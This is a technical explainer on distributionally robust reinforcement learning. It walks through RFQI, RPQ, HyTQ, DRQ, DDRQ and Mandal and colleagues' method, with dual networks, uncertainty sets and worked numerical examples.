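| Source | Data | Uncertainty set | Samples that suffice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, Si and colleagues (2023) | simulator | KL | $\dfrac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^5\,\xi^2\,p_{\min}^6\,\rho^4}$ |
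| Wang, Si and colleagues (2024) | simulator | KL, small radius | $\dfrac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^4\,\xi^2\,p_{\min}^3}$ |
| Wang, Zou and Wang | simulator | KL | $\dfrac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^5\,\xi^2\,p_{\min}^2}$ |
| Wang, Zou and Wang | simulator | total variation, chi-square | $\dfrac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^5\,\xi^2}$ |
| Jiao and Li | simulator | total variation | $\dfrac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^3\max\{1-\gamma,\rho\}\,\xi^2}$ |
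| Jiao and Li | single run | total variation | $\dfrac{1}{\mu_{\min}(1-\gamma)^3\max\{1-\gamma,\rho\}\,\xi^2} + \dfrac{t_{\mathrm{mix}}}{\mu_{\min}(1-\gamma)}$ |

These are upper bounds, so a smaller entry may reflect a sharper proof or a better algorithm. Rows with different uncertainty sets cover different problems. The single-run bound also assumes that the data-collecting policy keeps visiting every state and action, and it goes to infinity as $\mu_{\min}$ approaches zero. The tabular method does not work with continuous states because each bisection step needs many visits to the same state and action, and the cart almost never returns to exactly the same state.

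## How does an auxiliary network learn the worst-case term from recorded data?

Robust fitted Q-iteration (RFQI), which Panaganti and colleagues introduced in 2022, learns from a fixed set of recorded transitions $(s_i,a_i,r_i,s'_i)$. It builds on fitted Q-iteration, a relative of DQN. Each round of fitted Q-iteration uses the current Q-function to compute a target for every recorded transition, then fits a new Q-function to these targets by least squares. RFQI uses the total variation worst case to compute the targets, so it needs the best cap $\eta$ for every state-action pair in the data.

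A continuous state space has too many caps to find one at a time. A dataset of a million transitions, the size used for the harder RFQI tests, contains close to a million different state-action pairs, and the best caps change in every round along with the Q-function. Searching for each cap separately would also mean fitting most of them to a single observed next state. The learner therefore has to pool information from similar states and actions, which neural networks do well.

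### One loss for every cap

Assume for now that the lowest value of any state is 0. For a single state and action, the total variation dual then maximises $\mathbb{E}[\min(V(s'),\eta)] - \rho\eta$. Since $\min(V,\eta) = \eta - (\eta - V)_+$, this is the same as minimising

$$\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim P^\circ_{s,a}}\big[(\eta - V(s'))_+\big] - (1-\rho)\,\eta.$$

RFQI replaces the number $\eta$ with a function $g(s,a)$ and averages the expression over the distribution $\mu$ of state-action pairs in the data:

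$$L_{\text{dual}}(g) = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mu,\; s'\sim P^\circ_{s,a}}\Big[\big(g(s,a) - V(s')\big)_+ - (1-\rho)\,g(s,a)\Big].$$

The total variation dual is linear in the expectation over next states, so this expectation and the one over state-action pairs combine into a single average over recorded transitions. Gradient descent can therefore train a neural network $g$, the dual network, on the whole dataset, as in regression.

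This is the quantile regression loss, apart from a term that does not depend on $g$. It trains the network to output the level that the next-state value stays below with probability $1-\rho$. At a radius of 0.5, for instance, the dual network learns the median next-state value.

In the running example (10 with probability 0.9, 0 with probability 0.1, radius 0.1), suppose the network initially outputs $g = 6$. A good outcome contributes $0 - 0.9 \times 6 = -5.4$ to the loss and a bad one contributes $6 - 5.4 = 0.6$, for an average of $-4.8$. For $g$ between 0 and 10, the average loss is $-0.8g$, so gradient descent raises $g$. For $g$ above 10, the average loss is $0.1g - 9$, so gradient descent lowers $g$. The output settles at 10, where the loss is $-8.0$, the negative of the worst-case value.

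The regression target for the Q-network uses the same expression with its sign reversed:

$$y = r + \gamma\Big[(1-\rho)\,g(s,a) - \big(g(s,a) - V(s')\big)_+\Big].$$

With $g = 10$, the bracket is either 9 or $-1$, the same two values that the stored cap gave in the tabular case. Least-squares regression pulls the Q-network towards the average of its targets, which is the correct 8.0.

### Why the minimum can move outside the average

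The robust Bellman equation requires a minimum over $\eta$ at each state and action. The dual loss averages first and then takes a single minimum over functions of the state and action. Panaganti and colleagues use a theorem from Rockafellar and Wets's textbook *Variational Analysis* to justify exchanging the minimum and the average.

A function's loss at each pair is at least the minimum for that pair, so the minimum average loss over functions is at least the average of the separate minima. The function $g$ that returns the best cap at each pair attains this average, provided that $g$ belongs to the set of functions being considered. The theorem covers sets in which replacing a function's values on part of the domain with other bounded values always gives another function in the set, such as the set of all functions with a finite average size. It also requires the expression being minimised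 to be continuous in $\eta$ and measurable in $(s,a)$, which ensures the averages exist.

Rectangularity also matters here because it allows each cap to be optimized separately. If a single motor strength determined all the transitions, the caps would depend on each other, and the separate minima would no longer give the worst case.

The theorem determines $g$ only at state-action pairs that $\mu$ produces. Other pairs have no weight in the loss, so the network's output there depends entirely on how it generalises. Rare pairs have little weight, so if the cart rarely reaches steep angles in the recorded data, the dual network can be badly wrong at those angles while its average loss is close to the minimum.

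### Networks that are too small or too flexible

A real network cannot represent every function. An extreme example is a network that must output the same number for every input. Half of its data come from the running example and half from a second pair, whose next state is worth 4 with probability 0.9 and 0 with probability 0.1. The best caps for the two pairs are 10 and 4, which give worst-case values of 8.0 and 3.2. Raising the shared cap from 4 to 10 lowers the first pair's loss by 0.8 per unit and raises the second's by 0.1, so the network outputs 10. The first pair's value is then correct, but the second's is $3.6 - 1.0 = 2.6$ instead of 3.2.

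Panaganti and colleagues assume that the gap between the best loss in the network class and the best loss over all functions is at most a constant $\varepsilon_{\text{dual}}$. In this case the gap is 0.3, the average of 0 and 0.6. The assumption bounds an average, so it allows much larger errors on a small share of the data.

A network that is too small makes the estimated worst-case value too low, because any fixed cap gives a lower bound. This extra caution does not necessarily make the policy more robust. If the network output a single number above every next-state value, it would subtract the same amount from every target, and the ranking of actions would match that of ordinary Q-learning.

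Too much flexibility causes the opposite error. A network that memorised the data could set $g(s_i,a_i) = V(s'_i)$ for every transition. This chooses the best cap for each observation and gives 8.1 in the example instead of 8.0. RFQI's error bound accordingly grows with the size of both function classes and shrinks with the amount of data.

### The RFQI algorithm

The algorithm takes the dataset of $N$ transitions, the radius $\rho$ and two classes of functions, one for $Q$ and one for $g$. It starts with $Q_0 = 0$ and repeats these steps for $k = 0, 1, \dots, K-1$:

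1. Compute $V_k(s'_i) = \max_b Q_k(s'_i,b)$ for every recorded next state.
2. Fit the dual network $g_k$ by minimising
$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[\big(g(s_i,a_i) - V_k(s'_i)\big)_+ - (1-\rho)\,g(s_i,a_i)\Big].$$
3. Compute the target for every transition:
$$y_i = r_i + \gamma\Big[(1-\rho)\,g_k(s_i,a_i) - \big(g_k(s_i,a_i) - V_k(s'_i)\big)_+\Big].$$
4. Fit $Q_{k+1}$ by minimising $\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \big(y_i - Q(s_i,a_i)\big)^2$.

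After the last round, the policy chooses the action with the highest $Q_K(s,a)$ in each state. Removing step 2 and using $r_i + \gamma V_k(s'_i)$ as the target gives ordinary fitted Q-iteration.

Panaganti and colleagues trained the networks with the Adam optimiser on batches of 1,000 transitions, for up to 500,000 iterations, instead of completing each minimisation as in this outline. Their dual network has two hidden layers of 64 units each, compared with layers of 400 and 300 units in the Q-networks.

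Like all methods that learn from recorded data, the practical version must handle actions missing from the dataset. The maximum in step 1 may select an action that was never recorded in that state, where the Q-value is little more than a guess. The code therefore builds on batch-constrained deep Q-learning (BCQ), an existing method for recorded data. One network generates actions that resemble the recorded ones, and another adjusts them slightly. Two target Q-networks score each candidate, and the algorithm uses 0.75 times the lower score plus 0.25 times the higher one, which adds some caution even without the uncertainty set. RFQI differs from BCQ in only two lines, the dual update and the target, so comparing the two isolates the effect of the worst-case term.

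### The fail state

The dual loss sets the lowest value of any state to 0. Panaganti and colleagues justify this by assuming that the environment has a fail state, where the reward is always 0 and which no action can leave under any dynamics in the uncertainty set. Their rewards lie between 0 and 1, so no state can have a value below 0, and the minimum term disappears from the total variation formula.

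The assumption also reduces the data the method needs. The worst-case distribution moves a probability of $\rho$ to the fail state, whose value is known without observation, and leaves the rest on next states that the nominal environment produces. The dataset therefore has to cover only the states and actions that policies reach in the nominal environment, and it needs no transitions from the worst-case environments.

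Panaganti and colleagues give a collapsed robot that cannot get up as an example of a fail state. CartPole also has a fail state, because the episode ends when the pole tips too far and the agent earns no more points.

The assumption is wrong for tasks with penalties. In MountainCar, another standard test, an underpowered car loses one point per step until it reaches the top of a hill, where the episode ends. The end of the episode has a value of 0, which is the highest value in this task. If the next state is certain to be worth $-50$, the simplified formula with a radius of 0.1 sets the cap to $-50$ and returns $-45$, so the supposed worst case is better than the nominal one. If the cap cannot be negative, as in RFQI's theory, the formula returns $-50$ and provides no robustness. LunarLander deducts 100 points for a crash, so a state just before a crash can also be worth less than 0.

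The assumption matters less in tasks that never end. The omitted term, $\rho$ times the lowest value of any state, is the same for every state and action. Leaving it out therefore shifts all the robust Q-values equally and does not change which action is best, as long as the network can output any cap. HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, continues after a fall, so it strictly has no fail state, but this alone does not invalidate RFQI there.

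### What a fail state does to the worst case

Even where the assumption holds, it affects which policies count as robust, because the worst case can send the agent to the fail state after any action, with the same probability $\rho$. Recall the choice between action A, with next states worth 90 and 10, and action B, with next states worth 80 and 60. B was the robust choice when 0.2 of the probability could move only between an action's own two outcomes. If the same 0.2 can move to a fail state, the values are

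$$\text{A: } 0.7 \times 90 + 0.1 \times 10 = 64, \qquad \text{B: } 0.7 \times 80 + 0.1 \times 60 = 62,$$

and A wins again, as it does in ordinary Q-learning. B becomes the better choice only when the radius exceeds 0.4. Both actions lose probability from their best outcome to the same fail state, so B's milder bad outcome counts for less.

In a simulator without random transitions, the effect is stronger still. If each action leads to a single next state, the best cap equals its value $V(s')$, and the target becomes

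$$y = r + \gamma(1-\rho)\,V(s').$$

This is the ordinary Q-learning target with a smaller discount factor. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\rho = 0.5$, the new factor is 0.495, and a reward ten steps away has a weight of about 0.0009 instead of 0.90.

CartPole is such a simulator, since the position, speed, angles and push determine the next state exactly. The agent earns one point per step until it fails, so at any discount factor the best policies keep the pole up as long as possible. If the networks were exact, RFQI and ordinary Q-learning would have the same best policies on CartPole, and neither would assign a higher value to the early correction that helps with a weak motor. Any advantage for RFQI in CartPole tests must come from training or from approximation errors.

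One possible source is the dual network. When its output $g$ differs from the next-state value, the bracket in the target falls by $\rho$ for each unit that $g$ is too high and by $1-\rho$ for each unit that it is too low. A small network will tend to make larger errors where values change quickly, for example near the angles where the pole falls, and the lower targets could steer the agent away from those angles. This effect is not part of the method's design, and the total variation worst case does not guarantee it.

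### Dual networks for other divergences

RFQI covers only total variation, because the chi-square and KL formulas contain a root or a logarithm of an expectation. These appear when algebra eliminates one of the dual's two unknowns, the charge $\lambda$ for distance and the number $\eta$ that makes the probabilities sum to 1. With both in place, the worst case is

$$\max_{\lambda \ge 0,\;\eta}\ \mathbb{E}_{s'\sim P^\circ_{s,a}}\Big[\eta - \lambda\rho - \lambda\, f^*\!\Big(\frac{\eta - V(s')}{\lambda}\Big)\Big], \qquad f^*(x) = \max_{t\ge 0}\,\{xt - f(t)\},$$

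where $f$ is the function that defines the divergence. The whole expression is an average over next states, so the exchange of minimum and expectation works again. For KL, $f^*(x) = e^x - 1$. For chi-square, $f^*(x) = x + x^2/2$ when $x$ is at least $-1$, and $-1/2$ otherwise.

In *Model-Free Robust φ-Divergence Reinforcement Learning Using Both Offline and Online Data*, Panaganti, Wierman and Mazumdar (2024) drop the radius and let the designer fix $\lambda$ instead. The worst case may then use any distribution that reweights the nominal next states, but a penalty of $\lambda$ times the divergence is added. Only $\eta$ remains to be learned, and a dual network with one output represents it. Like RFQI, their algorithm, robust φ-regularised fitted Q-iteration (RPQ), trains the dual network first and then the Q-network.

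For chi-square, the dual loss becomes

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{(g(s,a) - V(s'))^2}{2\lambda} - V(s')\Big],$$

as long as no next-state value exceeds $g$ by more than $\lambda$. The second term does not depend on $g$, so the dual network simply learns the mean next-state value by least squares. In the example the mean is 9. With $\lambda = 6.7$, the value used in the target is $10 - 1/13.4 = 9.93$ after a good outcome and $0 - 81/13.4 = -6.04$ after a bad one. The average is 8.33, which consists of the chi-square worst case at radius 0.1, 7.66, and a charge of 0.67 for the divergence.

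A fixed penalty $\lambda$ is harder to interpret than a radius because it allows different amounts of change at different states. If the two next states had values of 20 and 0 instead of 10 and 0, the worst distribution at $\lambda = 6.7$ would diverge from the nominal one by 0.4, four times as much as before. States whose next states differ widely in value therefore receive more protection, and multiplying all rewards by a constant changes how robust the policy is.

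Total variation with a fixed penalty $\lambda$ needs no dual network. The 2024 paper by Panaganti and colleagues also presents HyTQ, an algorithm for this case that combines recorded data with new interaction. Its dual network outputs a value $g$ between 0 and $\lambda$, and its target uses $\min(g, V(s'))$. Since this minimum never falls as $g$ rises, $g = \lambda$ is optimal for every state and action. The exact method therefore clips next-state values at $\lambda$. In the example, any $\lambda$ of 10 or more leaves the mean at its ordinary value of 9, while $\lambda = 5$ lowers it to 4.5.

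HyTQ's main improvement over RPQ is that the recorded data can cover less. In each round, HyTQ runs the current policy in the nominal environment, adds the new transitions to the recorded ones and refits both functions, working backwards from the last time step to the first. The recorded data then have to cover only what the best robust policy would visit in the nominal environment, whereas RPQ generally needs data that cover all policies under a range of altered dynamics. The total variation results still assume a fail state. The paper is theoretical and does not show how well either algorithm trains in practice.

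### Learning both dual variables

Ghosh and colleagues restored the radius in 2025 by giving the dual network two outputs, one for $\lambda$ and one for $\eta$. They extend the exchange result to pairs of functions and minimise the negative of the two-variable expression above, averaged over the data. (Some signs in their printed formulas are inconsistent. The expression above is the one that follows from the dual.)

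The table shows the result for the running example at radius 0.1. The third and fourth columns contain the values that replace $V(s')$ in the Q-learning target after a good and a bad outcome.

| Divergence | Dual network's output | Good outcome | Bad outcome | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation, with a fail state | cap 10 | 9.00 | −1.00 | 8.00 |
| Chi-square | $\lambda = 6.7$, $\eta = 9.0$ | 9.25 | −6.71 | 7.66 |
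| KL | $\lambda = 8.8$, $\eta = 8.3$ | 8.97 | −6.39 | 7.43 |

All three averages match the exact worst cases. With the square root inside the formula, single transitions gave 8.36 for chi-square even with the right dual variable. The second output removes that bias but makes the targets noisier, because the chi-square and KL targets for bad outcomes are far below any value that could occur.

Dividing by $\lambda$ causes another difficulty. When an action has only one possible next state, the best $\lambda$ is 0, and small errors in $\eta$ become large errors in the target. With chi-square, an $\eta$ that is 0.5 too high at $\lambda = 0.01$ lowers the target by $0.25/0.02 = 12.5$. The problem is worse with KL because the ratio is inside an exponential. Ghosh and colleagues assume that the outputs stay in a range where every term of the loss is bounded, which for chi-square and KL means keeping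 $\lambda$ away from 0. This restriction matters most in simulators without random transitions.

Other recent work uses the same idea in new settings. DR-SAC, a method for continuous actions, trains a network on the KL dual. *Interactive Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Learning with General Function Approximation* (Ghosh, Atia and Wang, 2026) fits a dual function for each candidate joint policy of several agents.

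Both methods by Ghosh and colleagues collect their own data instead of starting from a recorded set. They therefore exclude worst cases that lead to states the nominal environment can never produce from the given state and action. Chi-square and KL exclude such states automatically, while total variation needs an extra assumption. Without this restriction, the value of an action could depend on states the agent cannot observe, and the interaction needed to learn a good policy could grow exponentially.

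## How can a Q-network learn the worst case while it interacts with the environment?

RFQI trains on a fixed dataset and keeps its Q-function fixed while it fits the dual network. An agent that learns as it acts gets only one new transition per step, and every change in its Q-values also changes the best dual variables. The chi-square and KL duals also need information from several visits to the same state and action. DRQ, the tabular algorithm by Liang and colleagues, collects this information in running averages. DDRQ, their version for neural networks, drops the averages, which changes the problem the agent solves.

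### Three learning speeds

DRQ stores four numbers for every state and action: the Q-value, the dual variable $\eta$ and two running averages, $Z_1$ and $Z_2$. In the chi-square version, with $c = \sqrt{1+2\rho}$, each step of the algorithm works as follows:

1. Take the action with the highest Q-value, or occasionally a random one, and observe the reward $r$ and the next state $s'$.
2. Compute the shortfall $x = \big(\eta(s,a) - \max_b Q(s',b)\big)_+$ and update both averages:
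$$Z_1 \leftarrow (1-\zeta_1)\,Z_1 + \zeta_1\,x^2, \qquad Z_2 \leftarrow (1-\zeta_1)\,Z_2 + \zeta_1\,x.$$
3. Adjust the dual variable:
$$\eta \leftarrow \eta + \zeta_2\,\Big(1 - c\,\frac{Z_2}{\sqrt{Z_1}}\Big).$$
4. Adjust the Q-value:
$$Q \leftarrow (1-\zeta_3)\,Q + \zeta_3\,\Big(r + \gamma\,\big(\eta - c\sqrt{Z_1}\big)\Big).$$

All four numbers belong to the pair $(s,a)$ that the agent has just visited. For other members of the Cressie-Read family, only the powers and roots change. The bracket in step 3 is the slope of the dual objective with respect to $\eta$, so the step moves this dual variable towards the value that maximizes the objective.

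In the running example (10 with probability 0.9, 0 with probability 0.1, radius 0.1), if $\eta$ is currently 12, a good outcome falls short of it by 2 and a bad one by 12. Over many visits, $Z_1$ approaches $0.9 \times 4 + 0.1 \times 144 = 18$ and $Z_2$ approaches 3. The slope is $1 - 1.095 \times 3/\sqrt{18} \approx 0.23$, so $\eta$ rises. It stops at 15.71, where $Z_2$ is 6.71 and $\sqrt{Z_1}$ is 7.35. The target in step 4 uses $15.71 - 1.095 \times 7.35$, which is the correct worst case of 7.66.

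DRQ averages before it divides. Without the averages, the single shortfall $x$ would replace both $Z_2$ and $\sqrt{Z_1}$. Their ratio would be 1 after both good and bad outcomes, so the slope would always be $1 - 1.095 = -0.095$, and $\eta$ would fall instead of rising. Averaging these slopes over many steps would not help, because the division has already removed the size of the shortfall.

The averages always contain shortfalls from earlier steps, when $\eta$ and the Q-values were different, so they have to change fastest and the Q-values slowest. For their test on a small grid, with $\gamma = 0.9$, Liang and colleagues set the step sizes at step $t$ to

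$$\zeta_1 = \frac{1}{1+0.1\,t^{0.6}}, \qquad \zeta_2 = \frac{1}{1+0.01\,t^{0.8}}, \qquad \zeta_3 = \frac{1}{1+0.005\,t}.$$

After a million steps, these are about 0.0025, 0.0016 and 0.0002. The averages then cover roughly the last 400 visits to a state and action, while a Q-value reflects several thousand visits.

Until step 100,000, $\zeta_2$ is larger than $\zeta_1$, so the dual variable moves faster than the averages it depends on, which is the reverse of the order the theory requires. Liang and colleagues' training curves run to 150,000 steps and already come close to the correct robust value, so much of the learning took place before the order switched. DRQ seems to work despite this, at least on this grid.

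### What the convergence theorem covers

Liang and colleagues prove that all four quantities converge with probability 1. The Q-values converge to the robust Q-function, the dual variables to their optimal values for that function, and the averages to the corresponding expectations.

The proof replaces the random updates with differential equations that describe their average behaviour, one for each speed. On the fastest scale, $\eta$ and $Q$ hardly move, and the averages approach the exact expectations. On the middle scale, the averages already match those expectations, and $\eta$ moves to a maximum of the dual objective. Because this objective is concave, any local maximum is also a global one. On the slowest scale, $Q$ moves towards its robust Bellman update and converges to the robust Q-function because the robust Bellman operator is a contraction.

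Random noise cancels out if each sequence of step sizes has an infinite sum but a finite sum of squares. The speeds separate if $\zeta_2/\zeta_1$ and $\zeta_3/\zeta_2$ both go to zero. (The paper prints these two conditions the wrong way round, but its examples have the right order.)

Unlike the algorithm above, the one in the proof updates every state-action pair at every step, which is impossible with a single run of experience. For updating only the visited pair, Liang and colleagues cite a 1994 argument by Tsitsiklis but do not work out the details. The algorithm in the proof also clips the Q-values to the range from 0 to $1/(1-\gamma)$ and the dual variables to the range from 0 to $\frac{c}{c-1}\cdot\frac{1}{1-\gamma}$. At a radius of 0.1 and $\gamma = 0.9$, the upper limit for $\eta$ is about 115. The clipping never excludes the best dual variable, so it has little effect in practice.

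A more serious objection is that the slope in step 3 jumps when $\eta$ passes the lowest next-state value, as Mandal, Murthy and Srikant point out in *Finite-Time Convergence of Single-Trajectory Chi-Square Robust Q-Learning With Linear Function Approximation*. In the running example, that value is 0, and the slope is 1 just below it and $1 - 1.095\sqrt{0.1} \approx 0.65$ just above it. At 0 itself, both averages are zero and the ratio becomes $0/0$. The jump violates an assumption of Liang and colleagues' proof, which requires the update rule to be Lipschitz, meaning that a small change in its inputs causes at most a proportionally small change in its output.

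The jump does no harm in the example because the best $\eta$, 15.71, is far from it. But if an action has only one possible next state, the slope jumps from 1 to $-0.095$ exactly at that state's value, which is where $\eta$ should settle. The proof therefore has a gap unless an added condition rules out such cases, though DRQ may still converge in them.

### The windy grid

Liang and colleagues tested DRQ mainly on Cliffwalking, the small windy grid, where the goal lies three squares along the bank from the start. The agent gains 5 points for reaching the goal and loses 1 each time it touches the water. They trained each agent for 3 million steps at a wind probability of 0.5, then ran 100 episodes at each of five probabilities from 0.5 to 0.9. They averaged the results over 100 random seeds.

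With a larger radius, the robot went further up the bank before turning towards the goal. A radius of 1.0 gave the highest returns at wind probabilities of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, and a radius of 1.5 gave the highest at 0.9. When Liang and colleagues raised the Cressie-Read parameter $k$, the robust value depended less on the radius, as the theory predicts.

These radii are much larger than the changes in the test. Raising the wind probability from 0.5 to 0.9 gives a divergence of less than 0.4 for the tested values of $k$. A set with radius 1.0 therefore contains the strongest wind, along with many dynamics that no wind of this kind could produce.

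The robust policies beat the ordinary one even at the training wind, which is odd because a fully trained ordinary policy is by definition the best one for the training environment. The discount may explain this. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a five-step detour reduces the goal's discounted value by 41%, so ordinary Q-learning strongly favors the shorter route along the water. If the reported returns are undiscounted, the detour does not reduce them. Some of the robust policies' advantage may then come from correcting this preference for the shorter route rather than from preparing for stronger wind.

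On this grid, DRQ converged faster than Liu and colleagues' multilevel Monte Carlo algorithm at chi-square radii of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, even though both used the same learning rate for the Q-table.

The differences were easier to measure in a second task, where the agent holds the right to sell an asset at a fixed price and decides when to use it. The model-based method needed fewer than 10,000 samples, DRQ about 100,000 and Liu and colleagues' algorithm about 10 million. This time, Liang and colleagues gave Liu's algorithm its own learning rate because theirs would have made it much slower. The robust policy earned more than the ordinary one when the price was more likely to rise, which is bad for the holder, and less when a fall was equally or more likely.

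### From tables to networks

DRQ cannot keep four numbers for each state of the cart, so DDRQ replaces the tables with networks. One network estimates the Q-values and another, the dual network, estimates $\eta(s,a)$. As in DQN, each has a target copy with older parameters. The Q-network minimises the squared gap to its robust target. The dual network adjusts $\eta$ to make the robust value as high as possible, rather than to match a target.

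There is no network for $Z_1$ or $Z_2$. Liang and colleagues explain that they reduced the three speeds to two because of the approximation error of neural networks and to use samples more efficiently. They gave these settings for CartPole and LunarLander:

| Setting | CartPole | LunarLander |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty set | chi-square, radius 0.3 | chi-square, radius 0.3 |
| Maximum number of steps | 100 million | 30 million |
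| Final share of random actions | 0.05 | 0.2 |
| Learning rate, Q-network | 0.00025 | 0.00025 |
| Learning rate, dual network | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| Update of the Q-network's copy | 100% | 50% |
| Update of the dual network's copy | 5% | 10% |

Both networks have two layers of 120 units. Every 10 steps, the algorithm draws 4,096 transitions from a replay buffer of one million and trains both networks on them. Every 500 steps, it moves the target copies' parameters the stated fraction of the way towards the current ones.

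The dual network's learning rate is ten times that of the Q-network, which follows DRQ's principle that the dual variable should adapt faster. The target copies, however, adapt in the opposite order. In CartPole, the Q-network's copy fully matches the network at each update, while the dual network's copy needs about 29,000 steps to close 95% of a gap. This delay is short relative to 100 million steps, but a Q-target that uses the copies combines new Q-values with old dual variables.

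### What a dual network learns from single transitions

Without running averages, the dual network sees one next state at a time. Putting a single transition in place of the expectation in the chi-square dual cancels the square against the root, and training then averages the result over many transitions. The dual network therefore solves

$$\max_{\eta}\ \mathbb{E}_{s'\sim P^\circ_{s,a}}\Big[\eta - c\,\big(\eta - V(s')\big)_+\Big].$$

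The plug-in estimator chooses a new $\eta$ for every observation, which gives back the ordinary Q-learning target. Here, the network has to choose one $\eta$ per state and action, so some robustness remains, but for a different uncertainty set. The formula is the dual for the set of distributions in which no next state is more than $c$ times as likely as in the nominal environment. Its value is the average over the worst fraction $1/c$ of outcomes, which is called the conditional value at risk in finance.

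At a radius of 0.1, $c$ is 1.095 and $1/c$ is 0.913, so the target is the average of the worst 91% of outcomes. In the example, this share includes all the bad outcomes, which have a probability of 0.1, and good outcomes with a probability of 0.813. Their average is $8.13/0.913 \approx 8.90$. With its best $\eta$ of 10, the dual formula gives the same value, $10 - 1.095 \times 0.1 \times 10 \approx 8.90$. The ordinary mean is 9 and the chi-square worst case is 7.66, so the robust target is less than a tenth as far below the mean as the chi-square worst case is.

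The gap widens with the radius:

| Radius | Highest probability of the bad outcome, chi-square | Same, single transitions | Worst-case value, chi-square | Same, single transitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.234 | 0.110 | 7.66 | 8.90 |
| 0.3 | 0.332 | 0.126 | 6.68 | 8.74 |
| 1.0 | 0.524 | 0.173 | 4.76 | 8.27 |

At DDRQ's radius of 0.3, the chi-square set allows the bad outcome to become more than three times as likely, whereas single transitions prepare the agent for an increase of only 26%.

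The root of an average is never smaller than the average of the roots, so single transitions never subtract too much for any $\eta$, and the target is either too high or correct. Raising the radius can correct the error for one state and action. In the example, a radius of 2.24 would bring the single-transition value down to 7.66. But the required radius depends on the probabilities and values of the next states, so no single radius corrects the error for every state and action.

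Averaging over the training batch before taking the root would not solve the problem either. The formula needs an average over the next states of a single state-action pair, but the 4,096 transitions in a batch come from different states and actions.

Apart from a constant factor, the dual network's objective is RFQI's quantile loss, so the network learns the $1/c$ quantile of the next-state value. At a chi-square radius of 0.3, this is the loss RFQI would use with a total variation radius of 0.21. The two methods build different targets from this quantile because RFQI also moves probability to a fail state.

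### The target in the published algorithm

The analysis so far assumes that DDRQ uses the paper's own dual formula with single transitions. The pseudocode for DDRQ, in the conference paper as well as in the preprint, has a different target. For chi-square it amounts to

$$r - \gamma\,c\,\big(\eta - V(s')\big)_+^2,$$

which lacks both the square root and the added dual variable that appear in the paper's definition of the robust Bellman operator and in DRQ.

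An agent could not learn a task with this formula as written. The dual network is supposed to maximize the expression, which it can do by outputting an $\eta$ below every next-state value. The shortfall is then zero, and the target is only the immediate reward. In CartPole, every action would have a target of 1, so the agent would not learn to keep the pole upright. Liang and colleagues report that DDRQ did learn the task and withstood changes in it better than DQN, so their code very probably uses another formula.

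The result depends on which one it uses. Restoring both the dual variable and the root gives the values in the table above, but restoring only the dual variable would give 2.28 in the example at radius 0.1, which is far too low instead of too high. The amount of caution would also depend on the units of the reward, because the formula would subtract a squared value from an unsquared one.

Liang and colleagues warn that learning at two speeds may leave the dual variable short of its best value. They expect this to lower the target further, which they regard as extra robustness, and they compare it to approximations in other well-known algorithms. Their argument considers only the error in the dual variable. It is correct if the expectation inside the root is exact, because any dual variable other than the best one then gives a value that is too low. With $\eta = 10$, for example, the exact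 formula gives 6.54 instead of 7.66. With single transitions, however, the same $\eta$ gives 8.90, because the error in the root outweighs the error in $\eta$.

Tests on CartPole cannot reveal the difference, because each push leads to exactly one next state. If the networks are exact, the chi-square worst case, the single-transition target and the ordinary target all equal $V(s')$.

### Turning the square root into a minimisation

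Mandal and colleagues remove the square root before any sampling takes place. They use the identity

$$\sqrt{z} = \min_{u>0}\Big\{\frac{z}{2u} + \frac{u}{2}\Big\},$$

in which the best $u$ is $\sqrt{z}$ itself. For $z = 54$, the mean squared shortfall in the example, $u = 5$ gives 7.9, $u = 10$ gives 7.7 and $u = 7.35$ gives the correct root of 7.35. For a fixed $u$, the expression is linear in $z$, so a single observed $x^2$ can replace its average without causing bias.

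The dual formula subtracts the root, so the minimum over $u$ becomes a maximum, and the worst case equals

$$\max_{\eta,\;u>0}\ \mathbb{E}_{s'\sim P^\circ_{s,a}}\bigg[\eta - \frac{c}{2}\bigg(\frac{\big(\eta - V(s')\big)_+^2}{u} + u\bigg)\bigg].$$

Mandal and colleagues define the chi-square divergence without the factor of one-half, so their radius is twice the $\rho$ used here. With $\eta = 15.71$ and $u = 7.35$, a good outcome gives 9.25, a bad one gives $-6.71$, and the average over outcomes is 7.66.

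Each transition also gives an unbiased estimate of the slopes. For a shortfall $x$, the slope is $1 - c\,x/u$ with respect to $\eta$ and $\frac{c}{2}(x^2/u^2 - 1)$ with respect to $u$. At the solution, the worst distribution multiplies the probability of each outcome by $c\,x/u$, which is 0.85 for the good outcome and 2.34 for the bad one. The dual variable $\eta$ therefore stops moving when these factors average 1, so that the new probabilities sum to 1, and the scale $u$ stops moving when the worst distribution lies on the edge of the uncertainty set.

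The two-output dual network by Ghosh and colleagues gives the same targets, 9.25 and $-6.71$, because the two formulas differ only in their variables. The network's output $\lambda$ equals $u/c$, and its other output equals $\eta - u/c$. Ghosh's derivation keeps both unknowns of the original dual, while the other eliminates one and then introduces a new one to remove the root.

Small values of $u$ are a problem here too, because the slopes divide by $u$ and $u^2$, and the best $u$ is zero when an action has only one possible next state. Mandal and colleagues impose a floor $\ell$ on $u$, which lowers the estimated worst case by at most $c\,\ell/2$. A low floor keeps this error small but allows large, unstable updates. For example, if $\eta$ is 0.5 too high while $u$ is at a floor of 0.001, the target falls by about 140.

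Sampling noise can push a single target above the true worst case, but the average target never exceeds it, whatever $\eta$ and $u$ the learner uses. Fitting these functions poorly therefore makes the agent's value estimates too cautious, whereas DDRQ's use of single transitions makes them too optimistic.

DRQ needs a separate speed for its averages because the slope contains a ratio of two of them. In the new formula, $u$ takes over the role of $\sqrt{Z_1}$, and $Z_2$ is no longer necessary. The objective is also jointly concave in $\eta$ and $u$ when both are linear functions of fixed features, so the learner can adjust them together at one speed. Mandal and colleagues divide the run into blocks. In each block, the algorithm:

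1. Makes a copy of the Q-function and keeps it fixed.
2. Uses the next $N$ transitions to fit $\eta$ and $u$ to the copy, and averages their parameters over these steps.
3. Uses another $K$ transitions to fit a new Q-function to the resulting targets.

The fixed copy has the same purpose as DQN's target network. For linear functions, it lets Mandal and colleagues bound the error after a finite number of steps, which Liang and colleagues' proof does not do.

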